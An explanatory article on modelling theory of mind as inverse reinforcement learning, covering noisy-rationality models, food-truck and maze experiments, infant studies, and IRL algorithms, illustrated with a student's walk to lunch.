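# Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning, and the assumption that people are rational

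## Basic ideas: reading minds from actions and inverse reinforcement learning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Some cognitive scientists describe part of this ability as a calculation that infers what a person wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a similar calculation in machine learning, in which a computer infers someone's goals from a record of their behaviour. Both need a model of how wants lead to actions, and the usual model assumes that people are rational, or rational apart from random error. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also make predictable errors in their choices. Researchers disagree about how much harm the usual model does and what should replace it.

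*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office to find a food truck. The campus has two parking spots, and three trucks might fill them: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean truck. From his path alone, people who watch this jointly infer that he wanted Mexican food most and that he wrongly expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

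Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, calls this everyday skill a "common-sense belief-desire psychology", in which people assume that others do what they believe will get them what they want. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, trace the term "theory of mind" to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have one. The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. A child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave, someone moves the toy to a cupboard, and the child has to say where Jill will look. Younger children name the cupboard, where the toy is, but typically during the preschool years they switch to the drawer, where Jill thinks it is.

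An observer can rarely tell from a single action which belief and which desire led to it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who already knows that he hates anchovies will conclude that he probably mistook the can for tuna.

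### A walk to lunch as a decision problem

To express this kind of reasoning mathematically, researchers describe the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The actor is the person whose behaviour is being studied, and the observer is the person or machine trying to infer the mental states behind it.

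We can simplify the campus to a row of nine squares, numbered from west to east. The Korean truck is on square 1 and the Lebanese truck is on square 9. The student starts on square 5 and can see both trucks. The state is the square he is on, and his actions are stepping west and stepping east. Each step takes him to the square he intends, but many decisions have less certain outcomes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of golf, where a player picks the club and the shot but cannot be sure where the ball will end up.

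Suppose the student wants Korean food. Eating at the Korean truck is worth 10 points to him, eating at the Lebanese truck is worth nothing, and every step loses him half a point. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and it represents what he wants. The numbers are arbitrary, but the penalty for each step matters because without it a long detour would be as good as the direct route, and an observer would learn little from the route he takes. A policy is a rule that says which action the actor takes, or how probably, in each state. "Step west from every square" is a policy, and a good one for this student.

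Rewards that come later can count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a lunch worth 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The walk to lunch is short, so γ can stay at 1 here, which means no discounting.

What the observer needs most is the value of each action, written Q(s,a). This is the total reward, less costs, that the actor can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, give the standard definition, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

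Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

R(s,a) is the reward or cost of the action itself, T(s,a,s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in that state. The sum is over all the states that might come next. If the student steps west from square 5, he reaches the Korean truck in four steps in total, so the action is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If he steps east, he has to come back and needs six steps, so the action is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is 1 less than stepping west.

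When outcomes are uncertain, a rational actor in the classical theory takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is the economists' word for value to the actor, and expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the building is back, so the student cannot see square 9 until he gets there. He values Mexican food at 20 and thinks the square is equally likely to hold the Mexican truck or be empty. Walking straight to the Korean truck is still worth 8. Going east to look is worth 18 if the Mexican truck is there and only 4 if it is not, because he then has to walk the whole row back. The expected utility of looking is 11, so he goes to look. If he thought the chance of finding the truck was one in ten, the expected utility would be 5.4 and he would head for the Korean truck.

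With these costs, a rational student steps east whenever p × (M − 6) is greater than 4, where p is the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck and M is what Mexican food is worth to him. If M is 14, he has to be more than 50% sure of finding the truck. If M is 26, he has to be only more than 20% sure. From this step alone, an observer therefore can't tell whether the student mildly likes Mexican food and is fairly confident of finding the truck, or craves it and has only a faint hope.

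### Running the model backwards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for a good policy given a set of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards from behaviour. Stuart Russell posed this inverse problem in 1998. In his version, as restated by Ruiz-Serra and Harré, the observer has measurements of an actor's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, along with the actor's sensory inputs where necessary and a model of the environment if one is available. The task is to find the reward function that the actor is optimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) likewise defines the task as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. This definition assumes that the actor is rational, and *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls near-optimality a central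 assumption of the field.

Cognitive scientists call their version inverse planning. Baker and colleagues (2009) compare it with vision, which infers a scene from an image, the reverse of what computer graphics does. Many scenes could produce the same image, just as many states of mind could produce the same walk, so the observer needs prior knowledge to choose among them. Some candidates are absurd, such as a reward function of zeros. It would fit the student's path perfectly, because if no lunch had any value and walking took no effort, every possible route would be optimal.

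In the lunch example, it is natural to treat the reward function as the student's desire, and his picture of which trucks are where and what his steps will do as his belief. The 2017 model by Baker and colleagues represents desire as a utility for eating at each truck, and belief as a probability for each arrangement of trucks in the parking spots. Ruiz-Serra and Harré likewise connect beliefs with the transition probabilities and with how much of the state the actor can observe.

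However, Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, finds "little agreement" on this mapping, since different models have treated the reward function as goals, desires, or intentions tied to a particular context. The formal terms also match the ordinary concepts only loosely. Someone may like coffee with sugar but neither by itself, or want coffee only after a meal, and assigning a number to each state does not capture the logic of such desires. For beliefs, the models score complete descriptions of everything the actor believes, while people usually guess at only a small part of this, such as whether a friend knew that there was old wine in the coffee cup.

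de Font-Reaulx objects to treating reward and value as the same thing. A woman who gets a flu vaccination need not find being vaccinated rewarding in itself; she wants to avoid the flu. On this account IRL recovers how much she values the outcome overall, which is a preference, and does not reach the reward that helped to produce the preference. The point matters for prediction. The student may be walking to the Korean truck because a friend eats there. An observer who writes down "Korean food: 10" will predict his lunches correctly until the friend changes trucks.

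The planner is whatever turns an actor's reward function into a policy, including the actor's skill, limits and biases. Behaviour depends on both the reward function and the planner, but the observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the student steps west. If he plans well, he probably wants Korean food. If he heads for whichever truck he notices first, the step shows which truck he noticed but almost nothing about his taste. To learn what he wants, the observer has to assume something about his planner.

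### Noisy rationality

The strictest assumption is that the actor always takes the action with the highest value, which fails when someone wavers. If a student can see both trucks and steps west and then east, he is not taking the shortest route to either. A strictly rational model gives his walk a probability of zero whichever truck he wants, so an observer using that model cannot explain it.

The usual remedy is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

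P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each action is its value of exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the actor chooses better actions. When β is zero, the actor chooses at random, and as β grows, the actor gets closer to perfect rationality. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the actor, so it is part of the observer's model and may not match how rational the actor is.

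For the student on square 5 who wants Korean food, the two values are 8 and 7. At β = 1, the probability that he steps west is exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(7)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Only the difference between the values matters. At β = 2.5, which best fitted people's judgements about the food trucks in the 2017 study by Baker and colleagues, the same difference of 1 gives 92%. Mistakes are rarer when the difference is larger. If the two values differed by 3, the student would take the better action 95% of the time even at β = 1. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and cost while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

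Now suppose the observer doesn't know which truck the student wants. Before the student moves, the observer considers the two goals equally likely, and whichever truck the student wants is worth 10 to him. Stepping west is better by 1 if he wants Korean food, and stepping east is better by 1 if he wants Lebanese. He steps west. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the step under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 0.73 for Korean and 0.5 × 0.27 for Lebanese, so the observer is 73% confident that he wants Korean food. At β = 2.5, the same step makes the observer 92% confident. The observer updates on each further step in the same way.

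| β that the observer assumes | Confidence in "Korean" after one step west | After two steps west | After one step west and one step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 99% | 50% |
| No noise at all | 100% | 100% | No explanation |

Each column shows the same walk, and only the observer's assumed β changes from row to row. If the student's actual β is 1 but the observer assumes 2.5, then after one step the observer will be 92% confident in a guess that is right 73% of the time. In this symmetrical example, the wrong β distorts the observer's confidence but doesn't change the guess.

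### Four kinds of actor

A perfectly rational actor always takes the best action given what he believes, but he can still be wrong about the world. The student who walks past the Korean food truck to look for a Mexican one that never came has not reasoned badly if he had good reason to expect it.

A noisily rational actor makes random mistakes, and makes serious ones less often. The mistakes don't favour either truck, so an observer who watches the student walk to lunch for a month can average them out.

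Systematic bias does not average out, because the errors go in a predictable direction. Watching for longer can therefore make an observer more certain of the wrong goal. Suppose the student sets out each day wanting Lebanese food but gives in to the smell of the Korean grill. An observer who assumes noisy rationality at β = 1 and counts one step west a day multiplies the odds in favour of "Korean" by about 2.7 each day. After ten days, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal.

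A boundedly rational actor has limited time, attention, memory or computation. Suppose the student can think only three steps ahead, and the Korean truck parks one square closer, on square 2. If he likes Korean food even a little, he will tend to walk there, however much he would prefer Lebanese, because the Lebanese truck is four steps away and he doesn't consider it. His errors consistently favor the Korean truck, so bounded rationality can produce systematic bias. But the cause is his short planning horizon, and an observer who knew about it could predict that he would turn east on any day when the Lebanese truck parked within three steps and the Korean truck did not.

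## The view that people understand each other by assuming rational action

One long-standing view in philosophy and psychology is that people make sense of each other by expecting others to act rationally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. The method works even on a chess computer whose program we have never seen. If it can capture our queen without losing anything in return, we expect it to do so.

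Baker and colleagues (2009) describe inverse planning as the same principle applied in reverse. Dennett describes a strategy that works, but it takes experiments to find out whether people's minds use anything like it. Some of the earliest evidence comes from babies.

### Infants and efficient action

Infants can't tell an experimenter what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at events. In a habituation experiment, the experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then changes something. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

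Csibra and Gergely describe one such experiment in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle repeated its jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight route was new. In experiments of this kind where the rectangle had never been in the way, so the jumps were pointless from the start, infants showed no such preference. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Csibra and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its actions are a rational way to reach it.

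Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance. An infant who knows any two of an action, its goal and the physical constraints of the situation can work out the third by assuming that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. This doesn't require reasoning about beliefs or desires. Gergely and Csibra argue that the same principle of rationality guides children when they later start to reason about mental states. If they are right, children expect rational action before they can do this, and the infant experiments are evidence only for that early expectation.

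However, simpler explanations could account for infants' responses to the jumping circle. Infants might just expect things to travel in straight lines when nothing blocks them, or they might learn during the experiment that this particular circle jumps only as high as it must. Liu and Spelke (2017) tried to rule out both in three experiments with 20 infants each, reported in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*.

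In the first experiment, infants watched a red ball with a face leap over tall walls to reach a cone, always clearing them by the same margin. Then a very low wall appeared, and the ball crossed it with either a new, low jump or a high leap that the infants had already seen. Both paths were curved, so an expectation of straight-line movement could not explain a difference in looking time. Infants looked at the needlessly high leap for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4. The second experiment used the same jumps but put the walls behind the cone, where they blocked nothing. Infants now looked at the high leap for 11.2 seconds and the low jump for 12.8, with no reliable difference, so a preference for watching high jumps does not explain the first result. In the third experiment, infants first watched the ball jump over nothing and then saw a wall in its way for the first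 time. They again looked longer at the high leap, for 12.5 seconds compared with 10.2. These infants had never seen the ball act efficiently, so they could not have learned to expect efficiency from its earlier behaviour.

The contrast between the first two experiments is the weakest part of this evidence. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was not significant (p = 0.081) when Liu and Spelke left out one infant whose looking times unusually influenced the result. The experiments also don't show whether infants were considering effort or the length of the path, since the high leap was both longer and more laborious. An older experiment by Gergely and colleagues suggests that infants consider more than path length. An adult switched on a toy light with her head while her hands were either free or occupied. Infants copied the odd method more often when her hands had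 been free, as if they assumed she must have had a reason to use her head.

### Rewards minus costs

An expectation of efficiency applies to how someone pursues a goal and leaves out why they chose that goal over another. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, extend the idea to cover both. They propose that people assume, from early childhood, that others choose whatever brings them the most reward after costs. "Naïve" here has the sense it has in "naïve physics", meaning an everyday theory that people hold without having studied the subject. In its simplest form, the value of a plan is

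U(plan) = R(outcome) − C(actions)

where R is the reward for the outcome and C is the total cost of the actions that lead to it. The observer assumes that the actor chooses among plans with noisy rationality and uses Bayes' rule to infer R and C together.

Experimenters can test the consequences of this subtraction. A woman who climbs to the top shelf for an orange must want it quite badly, but if she takes one from the table in front of her, she may want it only a little. Turning down the orange on the table shows that she hardly wants it. Leaving the one on the top shelf shows very little about how much she wants it, because the climb might have put off even someone who loves oranges.

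Young children reason this way. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. The puppet had picked each snack once, but the children said he preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children chose the one who preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

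Even two-year-olds consider how much effort an action takes when they judge character. In one study, children saw one puppet get a toy to play music on the first attempt and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for that puppet.

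The experiment most relevant to human error tested four-year-olds. Two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit, and one of them said "yuck" after tasting it. The children correctly identified that puppet as the one who had never tried the fruit before. They explained its bad choice by its lack of knowledge, which is consistent with assuming that the puppet chose rationally. An observer can explain a great many mistakes this way, and it is hard to say in advance which ones could not be.

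People can also interpret the costs and rewards of an action in more than one way. A man who runs around the park every morning may dislike running but want to be fit, or he may simply like running. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that people by default treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and look for another interpretation only when that one fails. Their theory needs some such default because the running alone fits either explanation.

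### Inferring goals in a maze

The experiments with children show that people draw the kind of conclusion the theory predicts. In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether adults also draw it as strongly as the theory predicts. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dots were aliens and that each was heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

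The maze had a wall in the middle, and in some clips the wall had a gap. In some of those clips, the alien walked around the wall even though going through the gap would have been a shorter way to B. Its latest steps, past the wall, fit A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely because they took into account the route it hadn't used. When the wall was solid, the same detour gave them no reason to doubt that the alien was going to B.

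In a second experiment, 16 other people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four trips by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. If the alien had made the same detour every time, it probably had an errand on the way, like someone who stops for groceries on the walk home.

Baker and colleagues compared four models with these judgements. Three were versions of inverse planning that differed in the goals an alien could have. The fourth used no planning, only the rule of thumb that an alien's goal is whatever its latest step pointed towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

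| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The latest step points to the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model. Most clips could not distinguish the two, because when an alien walks straight to its goal, every step also points toward that goal. The rule failed in the clips with a gap, where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. That experiment's argument for inverse planning depends on those clips. The third experiment distinguishes the models much more clearly.

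No single planning model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because observers settle on the type of goal that best explains everything they have seen in an experiment. To support this, they calculated how probable the animations were under each model. In each experiment, the model that made the animations most probable was also the one closest to people's judgements. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately.

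In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's ratings best when β, the rationality parameter, was 0.5, which describes a very erratic alien. The two models with richer goals did best at 2 and 2.5. The paths were the same for all three models, but the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, while the others could explain it as a change of mind or an errand. How irrational an actor looks therefore depends partly on how many goals the observer considers. With enough errands, any path would look rational. Bayes' rule limits this because the observer gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, but the observer has to decide how much lower.

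These results do not settle how people arrive at their judgements. People may apply a theory about rational agents, or they may imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own ability to plan. In the second case, they assume rationality only to the extent that their own planning is rational. They would also bring their own planning biases into their judgements, which could make those judgements more accurate when the actor shares the same biases.

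### The food-truck model, step by step

The aliens in the 2009 models could see the whole maze, so there was no need to model their beliefs. The 2017 model by Baker and colleagues adds beliefs by using a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor sees only part of the current state.

The first is perception. The student notices whatever is in his line of sight, and from his office door he can see only the near spot.

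Next he updates his beliefs, which start as a probability for each thing that might be in the far spot: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities based on what he sees. When he rounds the building and finds the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two drop to zero.

In the last stage, planning, the agent uses his updated beliefs to work out the expected utility of each action, subtracting a small amount for every step. He then chooses with noisy rationality, which means he usually favors actions with higher expected utility but doesn't always pick the best one.

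The observer runs these stages backwards. For a single action, the calculation is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the student's desires, S the situation, P what he perceives, and B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after looking. The last term on the right is the observer's prior, or how plausible each combination of beliefs, desires and situation was to begin with. The other three, from right to left, are perception, belief updating and planning. The observer multiplies all four terms for every combination and rescales the results, as before.

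The row of nine squares from the earlier lunch example is small enough to work through by hand. The student is on square 5, a building hides square 9, and walking straight to the Korean truck is worth 8 to him. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities for how much the student values Mexican food, 8 or 20, and two for how likely he thinks it is that the Mexican truck is on square 9, 10% or 90%. The observer starts by giving each of the four combinations a 25% probability and assumes that β is 1. The student then goes to look at square 9.

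| Value of Mexican food | Chance he gives the truck | Expected utility of going to look | Probability that he goes | Observer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 16.6 | over 99% | 84% |
| 20 | 10% | 5.4 | 7% | 6% |
| 8 | 90% | 5.8 | 10% | 8% |
| 8 | 10% | 4.2 | 2% | 2% |

The trip makes sense only for someone who loves Mexican food and expects to find it, so one decision raises the observer's confidence in the desire to 90% and in the belief to 92%. The two guesses depend on each other. If the observer then learned that the student had thought the Mexican truck was probably away, that would rule out both rows with a 90% chance and leave all the probability on the two rows with a 10% chance. The observer's confidence that the student loves Mexican food would fall from 90% to 76%.

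On square 9 the student finds the Lebanese truck and turns back. He is willing to walk eight more squares for Korean food when he could have Lebanese food right there, so he must like Korean food better. His return also makes it unlikely that he had been hoping for Lebanese food. The observer can therefore infer his full ranking, with Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third.

### How well the model matches people

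In Experiment 1, Baker and colleagues showed animations of this kind to 16 volunteers from a pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scenarios varied in the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out. Across the 73 scenarios analysed, the model's correlation with the average human rating was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

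They also tested three rival models. One assumes that the student always knows where every truck is. Another assumes that walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings directly from how far the student moved towards each truck. For this model, the researchers fitted ten weights to the participants' own answers.

| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Locations of food carts (Experiment 2) |
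|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the cost of walking from the model ruined its predictions about beliefs and worsened those about desires. This is good evidence that people reason about beliefs and desires together. But the motion-cue model did as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, even though it does not represent beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within each, and that it did worst of all the models on desires.

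The figure of 0.91 for desires also overstates the model's success. The 73 scenarios were variations on seven basic stories, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "looks behind the building and comes back". People's desire ratings differed between the stories but hardly at all within them. Once the researchers controlled for the story, the model's predictions about desires had almost no remaining relationship to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), so the model had in effect got seven patterns right. For beliefs, where small changes in the layout did affect people's answers, it kept a modest partial correlation of 0.28.

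Experiment 2 was harder for a model based on motion alone. Its 176 online participants saw the route of a man looking for lunch in a building with three hallways. Each hallway held an Afghani, Burmese or Colombian food cart. The man could see each cart once it came into view, but the participants could not see any of them. The participants knew that he liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to work out which cart was in each hallway.

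In one scenario, the man sees the north cart, walks on until he can see the west one, and then returns to the north. He passed up the north cart at first, so it was probably not an open Afghani cart. He came back without checking the east, so the Afghani cart must have been in the west and closed. That puts the Burmese cart in the north and the Colombian in the east. Participants overwhelmingly gave this answer, and so did the model. Over all 19 scenarios, the full model scored well above its rivals, and the motion-cue model reached only 0.61 with 48 fitted weights. But the rivals' scores are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.83 for the motion-cue model and 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model.

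The experimenters designed the paths in both experiments and asked participants to interpret them, so the best-fitting β of 2.5 describes how observers judge, not how reliably people choose food trucks. The study also left out irrational behaviour. The researchers produced 78 scenarios for Experiment 1 but excluded five from the analysis because those paths did not fit a rational agent. In Experiment 2, they told participants that the man would always search until he found the best open cart. The study is therefore strong evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes sense, but it has little bearing on how they interpret behaviour that doesn't. The five excluded scenarios might have been the most useful for investigating that question.

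Baker and colleagues recognise that well-known psychology experiments show people departing from expected utility. They suggest that walking to food is an ancient task which people may well plan efficiently, and that observers may extend the assumption of rationality to areas where it is false. They consider people's surprise at demonstrations of irrational choice to be perhaps the best evidence that everyday psychology assumes rationality. The surprise shows that people did not expect those particular errors, but someone whose everyday psychology allowed for plenty of temptation and forgetfulness could be just as surprised by a different kind of error.

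### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

In his 2019 article *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger generalises this line of work by proposing that an observer's expectations about how mental states lead to behaviour take the form of a reinforcement learning model. To predict what someone will do, the observer runs the model with the beliefs and desires he thinks she has. To explain what she has done, he inverts the model, inferring her beliefs and desires from her actions. Methods that engineers developed for machines can then serve as hypotheses about how human minds work.

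The proposal is attractive because the same model can infer desires and predict actions. An observer who concludes on Monday that the student loves Mexican food can predict that he will go straight to the Mexican truck on Tuesday, when it is in the near spot, even though the observer has never seen him do this. The prediction is possible because a desire carries over to new situations. A rule that linked the student's movements on Monday to the conclusion that he loves Mexican food would not help predict what he does on Tuesday.

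A modeller can partly answer Jara-Ettinger's objection about the person who wants coffee only after a meal by adding "has just eaten" to the state and giving coffee a high reward only when that is true. The model would then make the right predictions, but it would still contain a list of numbers instead of the rule that the observer has.

His objection about beliefs, that the models score complete descriptions of the world, is harder to answer because the number of descriptions grows so fast. There are three possibilities for the far parking spot and 24 for the carts, but twenty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a million, and a friend has opinions on far more than twenty things. Beliefs about other beliefs are harder still. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who thinks that the morning star is beautiful but "not nearly as beautiful as Julie wants him to think she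 is", and leave open whether models like theirs could represent such a thought. Their model also has no separate desire to find something out. In the model, the student goes round the building to get lunch, but many people would say he wanted to see which truck was there.

Baker and colleagues say their model is meant to describe the conclusions people reach, not the steps they take to reach them. An observer might guess the student's desires first, then use them to guess his beliefs, without ever considering all the combinations at once. This answers the objection about the amount of calculation, but it doesn't help with Harold, where the difficulty is in writing down the conclusion at all.

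Jara-Ettinger also accepts that theory of mind only approximates how people choose. A psychologist modelling observers is trying to explain that approximation, so its inaccuracy is not an objection to the model, but it is a more serious problem for an engineer whose machine has to find out what someone actually wants.

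## The view that a machine should treat people as noisily rational

The first IRL algorithms assumed that people act optimally. This assumption left too many possible reward functions and did not allow for mistakes, so most later methods assume that people are noisily rational.

### Which rewards make behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. Call the action that the policy picks in each state "action 1". The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

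(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under action 1, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to someone who keeps following the observed policy. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the observed action leads somewhere at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

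*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. An optimal actor always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The reward for the current state cancels out when comparing actions because the actor collects it whichever action it takes, so only the states the actions lead to matter.

The all-zero reward function always meets this condition, since it makes the left-hand side zero for any behaviour, and a reward of 7 in every state also meets it.

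Even among less absurd reward functions, more than one can fit the same behavior. Suppose the student always steps west along the nine squares until he reaches the Korean truck on square 1, where he stays. Ng and Russell attach rewards to states, so he collects a square's reward for each step he spends there. His policy is optimal if the truck's square has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, but it is also optimal if squares 1 to 4 each have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The second reward function would describe someone who likes the western end of the campus and doesn't care about lunch.

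Ng and Russell used a margin rule to choose among the candidates. For each state, the observer measures how much better the observed action is than the next best one, and picks the reward function that maximizes the sum of these gaps. The rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since doubling them all would double every gap. It also subtracts a penalty from the sum, equal to λ times the total size of the rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a larger λ favours simpler reward functions, with rewards in only a few states.

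The row of squares is simple enough to solve by hand. With γ at 0.9 and rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the rule gives these answers:

| Penalty λ | Reward on square 1 | Reward on the other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.96 | 1 | −1 on all of them |
| 0.96 to 2 | 1 | −1 on those furthest east, 0 on the rest |
| 2 to 11.4 | 1 | 0 on all of them |
| Above 11.4 | 0 | 0 on all of them |

The student's behaviour is the same in every row. Depending on λ, the observer concludes that he hates being anywhere but the truck, that he likes the truck and doesn't mind the walk, or that he wants nothing. His behaviour fits all three conclusions, so the observer cannot use it to choose λ.

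The rule also works badly when behaviour is inconsistent. If the student steps west from square 5 on Monday and east on Tuesday, both actions have to be optimal, so only reward functions that make him exactly indifferent between them fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that margin methods have difficulty when no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, either because people act imperfectly or because the observer's model leaves out something they care about.

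### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), stopped requiring a single answer or perfect behaviour. Their observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it with Bayes' rule. The likelihood of each observed action is proportional to exp(βQ), the noisy-rationality formula from the lunch example, with Q calculated separately for each candidate reward function. The method assumes that the actor is trying to maximise his reward and is not, for instance, trying things out to learn about them, and that his policy stays the same over time. The likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is then the product of the likelihoods of its actions.

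The all-zero reward function loses its advantage here. It predicts that the student will step west half the time, so stepping west on all ten days is strong evidence against it.

The observer still has to choose a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, and one concentrated near zero for problems in which most states hardly matter. For planning problems, where only a few goal states are valuable, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also prove that if the actor's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's rule picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is concentrated near zero. The penalty λ in the table therefore expresses a prior belief that most squares don't matter to the student.

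Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated actors in randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One kind of actor learned its policy by trial and error, and they stopped its learning shortly before the policy became optimal. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies based on those rewards performed better. Ramachandran and Amir also compared different priors on simulated adventure games with treasure, guards and traps. None of these experiments involved people. Both kinds of simulated actor were close to optimal, so the results show that the method tolerates small departures from rationality.

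### Maximum-entropy IRL and the taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues applied noise to whole routes instead of single actions. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and assume that a driver's reward for a route is a weighted sum of these features. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns on a road network do, the likelihood of a route is

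P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where f lists the route's features, θ lists their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the routes the driver could have taken. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely. There is no separate β, since the scale of the weights does the same job.

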